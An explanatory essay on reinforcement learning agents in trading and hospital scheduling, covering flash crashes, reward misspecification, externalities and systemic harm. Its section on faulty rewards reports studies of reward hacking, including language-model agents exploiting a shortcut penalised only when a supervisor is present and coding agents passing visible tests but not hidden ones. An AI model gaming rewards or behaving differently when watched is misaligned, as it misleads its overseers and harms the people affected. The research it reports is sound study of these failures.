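# Reinforcement learning agents in trading and hospital scheduling: flash crashes, unintended harm and the case for testing before deployment

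## What reinforcement learning agents are and where they trade and schedule

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to prefer actions that raise a number called its reward. The method first became famous through programs that play games and control robots. Researchers have since applied it to trading in financial markets and scheduling in hospitals, where an agent's decisions affect many people who had no part in setting it up. A trading agent's reward is usually some measure of profit, and a scheduler's might be the number of patients seen per day. Neither reward accounts for everyone affected. Heavy selling by one agent lowers the price for other investors, and a scheduler that keeps every slot full can leave some patients waiting too long. When many agents are at work, the damage can spread to a whole market,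 as in a flash crash (a deep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours, without any news to explain it), or to a whole group of patients who get care late. How much of this has happened in practice depends on what these agents are and who uses them.

### The parts of a learning agent

A broker's agent might have to sell 10,000 shares for a client within an hour. If it sells everything in the first minute, it will run through the buyers offering the best prices and push the price down. If it sells slowly, the price may fall in the meantime. The state is the information the agent has at a given moment: the shares left, the minutes left, the current price and the number of buyers waiting. The action is how many shares to offer in the next minute. The reward could be the money each sale brings in, minus what the same shares would have fetched at the price when the order arrived.

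A clinic's booking agent also has a state, actions and a reward. Its state is the diary of free slots, the list of waiting patients and perhaps each patient's record of missed appointments. It can offer a slot, book two patients into the same one, or hold one back for an urgent case. Its reward might be one point for every patient seen. In RL for medical treatment, according to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), the state is the patient's condition, the action is an intervention such as a dose of fluid, and the reward usually combines short-term signs of improvement with long-term outcomes such as survival.

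An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given state. The policy may be a few lines of instructions that a person wrote, or a large table or neural network produced by training.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. For every state s and action a, it assumes a fixed probability p(s', r | s, a) of arriving in a new state s' with reward r. That probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The assumption fits neither sector well. A hospital diary that lists patients but not how ill they are omits information that affects what happens next. In a market, the probabilities themselves change because, as the Wharton economist Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, each algorithm's environment consists partly of other algorithms that are also learning.

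An agent that chased only the next reward would sell too fast or book too tightly, so RL agents aim at the return, a sum of all later rewards in which the distant ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the clinic's agent makes one decision a day and γ is 0.9, a patient seen in ten days counts about 0.35 (0.9¹⁰) times as much as a patient seen today. If γ is 0.99, the patient seen in ten days counts about 0.90 times as much. The choice of γ matters a good deal in medicine because the effect of a late appointment may appear only after months. Even when γ is 0.99, an event 180 days away keeps only about a sixth of its weight, if the reward includes it.

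At the start, the agent has no reliable estimate of which actions earn the most reward, so it has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. A common method is to take the action with the best current estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise, perhaps one time in ten at first and less often as the estimates improve. In a simulator, exploration uses only computing time, but in a live market it costs money, and in a clinic it means experimenting with patients' appointments.

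### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning, the method in Goldstein's own trading experiments, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions after that. After every step the agent revises one entry:

Q(s,a) becomes (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s',a')]

Here r is the reward just received, max Q(s',a') is the highest entry for the agent's new state, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new experience.

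Suppose the selling agent has 4,000 shares and ten minutes left, and its table lists a value of 100 for offering 1,000 shares now. It offers them after a small price rise and earns a reward of 50. The best entry for the next state is 80. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 50 + 0.9 × 80 = 122. The agent then updates the original entry to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 122 = 102.2.

The agent might next take the same action in the same state when the market has few buyers, and receive a reward of −200. With everything else unchanged, the new evidence is −200 + 72 = −128, and the entry falls to 0.9 × 102.2 + 0.1 × (−128) = 79.18. If the entry for waiting is 95, the agent will wait from then on. Because it no longer offers the 1,000 shares, it gathers no more evidence on whether the loss was bad luck. Only exploration can correct the entry, and there is usually little exploration left late in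 training.

The formula has no term for other traders, patients or the law, so these affect the table only if they affect the reward r, now or later.

A table works only for small problems. One that covers ten levels of shares left, sixty minutes, five price bands and four possible actions has 12,000 entries, and a real order book or hospital diary has far more states. Larger systems therefore replace the table with a neural network that estimates the entries, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. The update works in much the same way, but a person can no longer read the policy line by line.

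### Agents that stop learning and agents that do not

Some developers freeze an agent's policy after training, while others let the agent keep updating it in use. A frozen agent that passed a test in March still has the same policy in June, though the market or the patients may have changed. An agent that keeps learning may be following a policy by then that nobody has tested.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes offline RL, which learns from fixed records, from online RL, which learns by interacting. Most healthcare work is offline, because exploring on patients is unacceptable where a wrong action could harm them. But records cover only what clinicians chose to do, and a learned policy may favour a rare action with little data to support it. If a clinic has never double-booked its frailest patients, its records cannot show what would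 happen if it did.

Trading gives agents more opportunity to learn while deployed, because orders are frequent and profits can be measured quickly. Goldstein describes algorithms that enter the target environment, try different strategies and update as results come in. But a bank can also train an agent in a simulator and freeze it before deployment.

### Fixed rules and language models

Most older trading algorithms follow fixed instructions, such as selling one sixtieth of an order each minute or selling if the price falls by 2%. According to Goldstein, reinforcement learning is new in that the algorithm finds a strategy that the people deploying it may never have envisioned. A fixed rule can also do serious harm, but its designers could in principle have foreseen that harm by reading the rule.

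Hospitals also use older systems without RL, and these can include machine learning. A program may learn from data to predict which patients will miss their appointments, while a manager writes the rule that double-books everyone with a risk above 30%. Perera and colleagues distinguish between asking "what will happen" and asking "what should be done", and only RL learns an answer to the second question.

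An LLM agent relies instead on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. The agent describes a situation to the model in words, asks for a decision and carries it out. Developers do use RL in building such models, but they reward things like correct answers and replies that people rate highly, not a trading desk's profit or a clinic's short waiting times. A new instruction in the prompt can change an LLM agent's behaviour at once, while a Q-learner would need many trades to adjust.

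LLM agents are still worth including as evidence, mainly because financial firms are now adopting them, so regulators tend to have them in mind when they speak of AI agents. They are also easy to study because researchers can put them in an artificial market without training them there first. But experiments on LLM agents and on Q-learners are at best weak evidence about each other. A panic among LLM investors might come from stories about panics in the model's training text. Q-learners aren't trained on text, so they could reach a similar result only through the rewards they received.

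### What financial firms have deployed

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, has the most detailed recent figures. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and questions changed between the two surveys. The results describe only the participating firms.

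Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives their answers by level of autonomy. A firm can appear in more than one row, and the last column multiplies each percentage by 105.

| Level | What the agent may do | Share of firms | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform or recommend; people decide | 80% | 84 |
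| Action within limits | Carry out actions under predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The most common agents help with office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. This figure can mislead because it counts a small adviser the same as a major dealer. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those most important to the firms' business.

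JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, all among the largest traders, do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that follows up a Financial Times report of 13 November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged that month that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions remains limited. The committee asked that safeguards grow along with the agents' authority. It expects the use of agents to change, and in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) it pointed to recent incidents that show how hard it is to align and control agents, singly and in groups. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor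 for financial stability, said that a financial system in which agents devise and execute trading strategies looks likely to arrive quickly.

The survey's levels sort agents by how much they may do alone, so they don't measure the use of RL. An agent at any level could be an LLM with a prompt, a trained RL policy or some mixture. The closest thing to a figure for RL is a ranking in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Respondents reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of RL or older staples such as supervised learning, but the ranking doesn't show how far RL trails the newer tools. The report suggests that ready-made products from outside providers may be easier to adopt.

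In trading, reinforcement learning is most likely to be used for order execution. A person or another program has already decided what to sell, and the agent works out only how to split the order over time, like the broker's agent above. Royal Bank of Canada has offered clients such a system, Aiden, since 2020, and describes it as using deep reinforcement learning. This use is compatible with a ban on AI that decides trades by itself, because people still choose what to trade, but it can still affect prices. Goldstein considers it natural for firms to add RL to the trading algorithms they already run, but he reports that researchers have no data on which market players rely on which algorithms. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether learning agents contributed to a sudden fall in a real market.

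### What hospitals have deployed

The published record suggests that RL scheduling in hospitals is a subject of research and not routine practice. Perera and colleagues reviewed 246 articles on RL in healthcare, most from 2020 to 2025, and list staff scheduling, bed allocation, emergency triage and patient flow among the uses researchers are exploring. Zhao reviewed the literature through 2025 and found most reported progress "far from routine intervention".

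Zhao ranks the evidence for a policy in ascending levels: a clinically sensible statement of the problem, checks on historical data, estimates of the policy's value, stress tests, a prospective study in a working hospital, and monitoring after launch. Studies of hospital operations, including appointment scheduling, can test policies in detailed simulators, which puts them at the middle levels. Their weakness, in Zhao's judgement, is that the simulated hospital may leave out how the organisation responds. For instance, receptionists who notice that a scheduler overbooks Monday mornings might start to keep a few Monday slots off the system, and a simulator that doesn't model receptionists would not show this.

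Learning systems have been used with real patients in another area of healthcare. Zhao describes HeartSteps, a line of work that helped to establish trials that repeatedly randomise the phone prompts sent to encourage healthy behaviour, along with simple learning methods that adapt the prompts to the user. Researchers can explore in this setting because an ill-timed message does little harm. Exploring is riskier in scheduling, where a badly chosen appointment can do a lot of harm and also takes a slot from someone else.

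A hospital or software vendor could be running a reinforcement learning scheduler without publishing anything about it, so the number in live use may not be zero. General figures on AI in hospitals would not settle whether any are in use, because those figures can include programs that read scans or predict missed appointments but don't schedule anyone.

Researchers in both sectors therefore have to rely on simulation for much of their evidence, and the two literatures differ on how far to trust it. Goldstein argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory than at work but an algorithm will not, so results from simulated markets are "quite credible" as a guide to real ones. Zhao is much warier, and warns that a good score on historical data is no evidence that a policy will improve care. Goldstein's point holds for the algorithm, which will apply the same update wherever it runs,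 but it does not cover the rest of the market, which the researcher also had to build. Goldstein himself expects human traders to remain, because they have information that the algorithms lack. If those people react in ways the simulator omits, the same Q-learner can produce quite different prices.

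## How a narrow reward produces harm that it does not count

*The dangers of reinforcement learning in the real world* (2019), an article from the British AI company Faculty, illustrates the problem with two simple thought experiments. In the first, a trading agent built to increase profits "might cause a flash crash while exploring a radical trading strategy". In the second, an agent that schedules visits between doctors and patients switches to a more efficient policy, and more cases of a disease go undetected as a result.

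The article gives each case only a sentence or two and presents both as possibilities, without a mechanism. As worded, the crash happens during exploration, while the agent is still finding out what its strategy does, whereas the missed cases come after the agent has learned a schedule that really is more efficient. Safer exploration might therefore prevent the crash, but it would not prevent the missed cases.

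### Four kinds of failure

Much of the vocabulary for such failures comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong.

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says it exists whenever the reward ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective. Suppose a clinic would rather see 28 patients, including every urgent case, than see 30 and leave two urgent cases waiting. A reward of one point per patient ranks the second outcome higher. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well by exploiting such a gap. But a gap does not necessarily lead to harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that even when two rewards rank some pair of policies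 differently, it may be unclear whether the policy that training produces is good, bad or disastrous.

A negative side effect is damage to something outside the task. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box. They classify this as a wrong objective, because the designer cared about the vase but wrote a reward that did not depend on what happened to it.

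Unsafe exploration is harm that an agent causes by trying an action to learn its result. It can happen even when the reward is perfect. For example, if the reward includes a large penalty for breaking a vase, the agent learns nothing from that penalty until it has broken one.

A negative externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who decides. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. The two can differ, however, because a designer may know about an externality and deliberately leave it out of the reward. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) accordingly distinguishes rewards that fail to capture what the designers intended from rewards that capture it but cause harm to other people.

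One event can belong to several of these kinds, as both thought experiments do.

| Kind of failure | Question to ask | Trading agent | Hospital scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Would the designers reject the result despite the high reward? | Only if the firm wanted more than profit | Yes, if the hospital wants to find disease |
| Negative side effect | Did the agent damage something outside its task? | Yes, the market's ability to set prices | Yes, the detection of disease |
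| Unsafe exploration | Did the harm come from trying something to learn its result? | Yes | No, unless the agent tests schedules on patients |
| Externality | Do people other than the decider bear the cost? | Yes, other investors | Yes, patients, though the hospital may later pay for costlier treatment |

Simple random exploration is unlikely to produce Faculty's crash unless a single order is large enough to cause it. If an agent acts at random one time in ten and has four possible actions, it tries any given unfavoured action on about one step in forty. The chance that it would try the largest possible sale ten times in a row is less than one in ten quadrillion. A crash is more likely if the agent explores by sticking to one plan for a while, and Amodei and colleagues suspect that such methods have more potential for harm than random ones. The radical strategy might also make money, for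 instance if the agent can buy back at the bottom. The agent would then repeat the strategy, and later crashes would result from the reward rather than from exploration.

### When the agent's best policy lowers welfare

Write J(π) for the return an agent can expect from following policy π:

J(π) = E[G]

G is the discounted sum of rewards, as before, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. A welfare function adds what happens to other people:

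W(π) = J(π) + w₁H₁(π) + w₂H₂(π) + …

Here H₁(π) is the expected gain or loss to the first person affected, discounted in the same way, and w₁ is the weight given to that person's interests. Training raises J, while the other terms may rise or fall.

Suppose the broker's agent from earlier can choose between two policies. Selling slowly costs its client 20 and other investors 10, while selling fast costs the client 15 and other investors 40. With every weight set at 1, W is −30 for the slow policy and −55 for the fast one. J is −20 for the slow policy and −15 for the fast one, so a perfect optimiser sells fast. More data or a better algorithm would not change this, because the agent has estimated its own reward correctly. Amodei and colleagues also write that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

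In a market, the loss of 40 should include only harm that is not offset by someone else's gain. An investor who sells at a depressed price loses what the buyer gains, and with equal weights the two cancel out in W. The remaining harm includes trades that fall through and firms having to sell sound assets at a bad moment. The depth of a price fall is therefore a poor measure of the damage to welfare. Losses in a hospital are offset less, because although another patient may benefit from the slot, nobody gains from the tumour that went unnoticed.

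Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated the conflict with a Q-learning agent that travels along a line towards a goal. It can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that lowers its reward but cleans up some of the pollution. Its reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while a second party suffers from the pollution. Without a subsidy, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, and the sum of the two parties' rewards stayed low. When the second party paid a fixed subsidy for the detour, pollution fell and the sum rose markedly. The payment does not explain the rise, because it cancels out in the sum. The environment is a toy, but the agent used the same tabular method in both runs and only its incentives differed.

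### What capable agents did with faulty rewards

For years the evidence on reward hacking was largely anecdotal. Whittlestone and colleagues, for example, recount how a boat-race agent drove in circles knocking over targets and never finished the race. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set out to study the problem systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators, covering highway traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained agents on a faulty reward, called the proxy, then scored them on a "true" reward not used in training. To vary the agents' ability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

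More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The true reward dropped for five of the nine faulty rewards, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions.

In one case, an agent controlled a few cars among many human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones. The passengers on the ramp stayed stuck, and the average commute became much longer. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

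Finer control and longer training mattered as well as network size. When agents had finer control of the cars' acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, then only the proxy reward.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when hacking occurred, so the problem was not simply that these rewards were bad ones. The bad behaviour was also hard to catch by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors that Pan and colleagues tried scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

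*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the trained agents in three of these simulators with an ordinary starting policy, such as a standard model of human driving. The table gives the true rewards of both, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations | Trained on the true reward |
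|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In traffic, training on the proxy made the result about 25 times worse than not training at all. Higher speed does go with shorter commutes under normal driving, but Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this correlation offers little protection because human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp. The normal data therefore contain almost nothing about that situation, which is where the optimiser ends up. They propose penalising the agent for reaching situations that the ordinary policy rarely reaches. This worked in all three simulators, though the table shows the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

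More recent work gives less support to the idea that greater ability itself worsens the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used RL to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles. On a miniature boat race, the larger models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. On another puzzle, a shortcut carried a penalty only while a supervisor was present. The hidden score on that puzzle improved with size, from near 0 in the small models to about 10 in most runs at 7 billion parameters and about 25 at 14 billion. The visible reward was still much higher, at about 25 for the 7-billion model and 40 for the 14-billion model.

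Çağatan and Zhao trace these failures to too little exploration. The agent finds a nearby source of reward right away and never tries a full lap. This complicates the lesson of the flash-crash example, because an agent that explores cautiously may avoid harming bystanders during training but then settle on a worse policy.

Results for coding agents are similarly mixed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents revise programs until the programs passed a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, but no model closed the gap. Among the worst cases, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a faulty reward when they had not first seen examples of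 cheating.

The sudden shifts remain hard to foresee. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training begins, the step at which half of the model's sampled attempts will exploit the reward. The prediction is a probability distribution because runs with identical settings can differ, and a model that rarely cheats at first may discover an exploit and soon use it much more often.

So greater ability does not always lower the true reward, though one might have concluded in 2022 that it did. The evidence better supports the finding that a high score on the stated reward is weak evidence about the true one. None of these experiments involved trading or hospital scheduling, and the closest to either sector used pandemic and insulin simulators.

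### A wrong reward or a disputed one

Two of these studies use the insulin simulator with the proxy and true rewards reversed, so spending more to lower a patient's health risk counts as a failure in one and a success in the other. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for lowering health risk but took cost as the true reward, on behalf of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Their treatment cost more overall, even though avoiding one $1,350 emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. Laidlaw and colleagues took health as the true reward and used a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

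One way to tell whether a reward was misspecified is to ask whether its designers would have changed it if they had foreseen the result. If they would have kept it, their critics are disputing the designers' values or the rules they work under.

A fund's trading agent may lawfully sell shares as the price falls, to limit its clients' losses. Its sales push the price down further, and other investors lose money. The fund's managers would probably keep the agent's reward as it is, since their job is to protect clients, so this looks like an externality rather than a misspecification. The selling may not even lower welfare, because if the company is worth less than before, prompt selling brings the price to the right level sooner. The case against the fund is stronger if it sells so heavily that nobody can trade at a sensible price, but that is an argument about what the market's rules should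 allow. The managers would plainly have made a mistake if their firm also ran other funds that held the same shares, and the agent's sales cost those funds' clients more than they saved the first fund's clients.

A hospital that refuses overtime is harder to classify. Suppose the scheduler's reward deducts so much for each minute past closing time that the agent leaves the last slots of the day empty, and patients wait longer. If managers guessed at the deduction and were dismayed by the longer waits, they made an error. But other managers might have chosen it deliberately, because exhausted nurses make mistakes or resign. Pan and colleagues use the term "misweighting" for rewards that contain the right considerations in the wrong proportions, which assumes that right proportions exist. A researcher can specify them in a simulator, but in a hospital the nurses, the patients and the finance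 department may disagree about what they should be.

Whittlestone and colleagues expect that even well-meant rewards will favour the people who design or profit from them. That seems likely in both of these cases, because the other investors have no say in the fund's reward and patients on a waiting list rarely have a say in the hospital's.

### Can designers simply add what is missing?

When harm comes from a term missing from the reward, there is good evidence that adding the term can help. The agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the true reward beat the ordinary policy in all three simulators, and Helou got a large improvement from a single crude subsidy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer questions about charts but rewarded only for the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose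 only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer, each unit of reward brought more than four times as much accuracy. A broker that can measure how far its agent's orders move the price, or a clinic that knows which patients are urgent, has little excuse for leaving that information out of the reward.

Some harms are hard to penalise because they go unrecorded, such as the diseases a hospital fails to detect. The hospital could penalise each late diagnosis in its records, but a schedule that led to fewer tests would then produce fewer recorded late diagnoses and a better score. Amodei and colleagues add that designers cannot list in advance everything an agent might damage. Designers could instead penalise any change to the surroundings, but the agent would then also resist changes that other people make. A more refined penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened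 if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm. Someone carrying a heavy box should not suddenly let go, and a dealer who stops quoting prices takes liquidity away from everyone who relied on it. When many agents trade in the same market, it is also hard to tell how much of the damage each one caused.

A penalty for harm may also have little effect if the harm appears long after the decision. Suppose a clinic records late diagnoses and sets the penalty at 100 points, against one point for each patient seen. If the diagnosis comes a year after the booking and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, the penalty is worth only about 2.6 points on the day of the decision, so seeing three extra patients outweighs it. The clinic can raise γ, but the agent then has to work out which of the year's thousands of bookings led to the late diagnosis. Whittlestone and colleagues describe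 this as a largely unsolved problem. The clinic could instead penalize an earlier sign, such as a missed follow-up visit, but that would be another proxy and would also miss some harm.

Even a harm that is easy to measure and appears quickly needs a weight in the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that avoids committing to one. It considers every reward that correlates with the stated one to a given degree, and trains the agent on the one under which it does worst. In one version, the true reward is a sum of known considerations with unknown weights. The resulting policies had better worst-case scores than those from the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The method protects against badly wrong weights, but only for considerations that someone has already listed.

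It also does not settle whose weights should count. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which deals with training language models on human ratings, a departure from the policy with the greatest total welfare leaves people who prefer what it gives up worse off and benefits people with the opposite preferences. Those who benefit have a reason to defend the existing reward. Whittlestone and colleagues mention a method that leaves more of the choice to people, in which developers train several policies, each for a different balance of aims. A hospital board could then compare the waiting times and overtime under each policy before picking one, though it would still be choosing on behalf of patients and nurses who disagree.

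## When many separate decisions add up to harm for a whole market or population

An agent's owner can check its trades or bookings and find nothing wrong, because some damage depends on what everyone else does at the same time. A fund might routinely sell a hundredth of its shares after a bad morning, but if every fund does so in the same minute, there may be too few buyers for anyone to get a sensible price.

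### Systemic and population-level harm

Systemic harm is harm to the working of a whole system that people depend on. *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), defines systemic risk in finance as a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. A steep fall in prices does not meet that definition by itself, but it would if dealers also stopped quoting prices and firms that needed cash could not sell sound assets.

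Population-level harm is a rise in the rate of some bad outcome across a group, and it may happen while everything seems to work normally. Suppose ten clinics, each with 1,000 patients, expect five late diagnoses per clinic a year, and a new scheduler raises that to eight. Nobody can identify which three patients at a clinic would otherwise have been diagnosed earlier. The clinic can't even be sure that anything has changed, since chance alone would produce eight or more late diagnoses in roughly one year out of eight. Across all ten clinics, the total is 80 instead of the expected 50, and chance would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 years.

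Harm is systemic when one person's loss depends on what others did, through a system they share. It is population-level when a common cause raises the rate of harm for the whole group. A large number of unconnected harms is neither. If a thousand investors each lose money because each bought a different faulty trading program, the total may be huge, but repairing one program helps only one investor.

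Some writers use "systemic" more loosely. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls a harm systemic if it is pervasively embedded in society. The paper adds that low-stakes decisions can be destructive in aggregate, and mentions evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States.

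### How one decision reaches other people

In a market, one investor's sale lowers the price, and other investors react to the lower price. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) models investors who must either stay or run, meaning sell or withdraw their money. A crisis follows if more of them run than the system can withstand. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis, while running brings in nothing. In the simplest version, a crisis occurs whenever the system cannot survive the exit of a share c/b of the investors.

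Danielsson and Uthemann then suppose that AI investors always get out in time, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, the threshold becomes

(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.25 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 15% in an all-human market and 20% in a market that is half AI. A system that could survive the exit of 18% of its investors would be safe in the first market but collapse in the second. The model shows how speed could make a market more fragile, but the speed advantage is assumed, not measured.

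Hospital patients share limited capacity, so scheduling one patient earlier can delay another. England's rule that specialists should see patients with suspected lung cancer within two weeks had this effect, though no algorithm was involved. *Under utilisation of the 2-week wait initiative for lung cancer* reports that specialists saw every patient referred under the scheme within two weeks. Before the scheme, they had seen 84% of all patients within that time. Among patients still referred by the ordinary route, the share fell to 75.5% in 2000–2001 and 60.9% the following year, as urgent referrals increased.

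Moving a delay from one patient to another can be right. *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System* describes an emergency department where a new priority list made urgent patients less likely to be treated late but made milder cases wait longer. The doctors refused to go back to the old software. Moving the delay causes harm when the patients who wait are sicker than their place on the list indicates.

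In a market, each sale makes the next more likely, whereas a full hospital schedule mostly moves delays from one patient to another. But hospital delays can also keep growing if family doctors respond to long waits for routine appointments by marking more patients as urgent.

### Twenty funds with a trigger price

An invented example shows when differences between traders protect a market. Twenty funds hold a share priced at 100, and each sells once if the price falls to its trigger price. Selling by other investors then lowers the price to 98.

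| Triggers | Each sale lowers the price by | Funds that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 98 | 0.1 | 20 | 96 |
| 98, 97.5, 97 and so on | 0.1 | 1 | 97.9 |
| All at 98 | 0.5 | 20 | 88 |
| 98, 97.5, 97 and so on | 0.5 | 20 | 88 |

When the triggers are spaced out and the sales are small, the first fund's sale lowers the price to 97.9, which is not low enough to trigger the second fund. If each sale instead lowers the price by 0.5, the first sale takes it to 97.5, which is the second fund's trigger, and the remaining funds all sell in turn. Spaced triggers protect the market only while each sale moves the price by less than the gap to the next trigger.

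A sale moves the price further when liquidity is low, and liquidity can vanish in a panic, as it did in the American flash crash of May 2010. Differences between the funds' triggers that would reassure a regulator surveying them on a calm day would give no protection on a day when each sale moved the price five times as far.

Even then, having different triggers helps somewhat. If the fund with the trigger at 97.5 had decided not to sell, the price would have stopped falling at 97.5 instead of 88. If every trigger had been at 98, one fund's decision not to sell would only have raised the final price to 88.5.

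Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested variety directly with LLM agents. Each agent had one job to send to either of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, and the larger server had room for six and the smaller for two. All the agents saw a record showing that the larger server, which had been down, was working again. When the instructions also explained that a recovery would last, all nine agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the larger server in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible.

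None of the agents gained by crowding. If eight others chose the larger server, an agent had a two-in-three chance of success there but was certain of a place at the smaller one. The researchers then gave agents in the same group different numbers, without telling them how to use them. With two other models, the agents spread out and completed more jobs than when they all had the same number. This is good evidence that identical information can cause crowding among LLM agents, though Q-learners with different trading histories might spread out without being given different numbers.

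### Algorithmic monoculture

Funds are more likely to share a trigger if they share the software that sets it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that they all fail together, and Breeden warns that trading agents that respond the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can also do harm when nothing has failed, even if the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced.

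In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a shared ranking that is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets the second name on the list, and the same mistakes affect both hires. If the second firm used its own recruiters, it would usually get the top name on a separate ranking. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

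The loss can be slight. In one of their examples, the total quality of the hires drops by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which works out an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result also applies poorly to hospitals because they don't compete for the best patients.

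*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to hospitals. It examines whether the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and calls each such case a systemic failure. Its measure divides the observed rate of systemic failures by the rate expected if each decision-maker's failures were independent of the others'.

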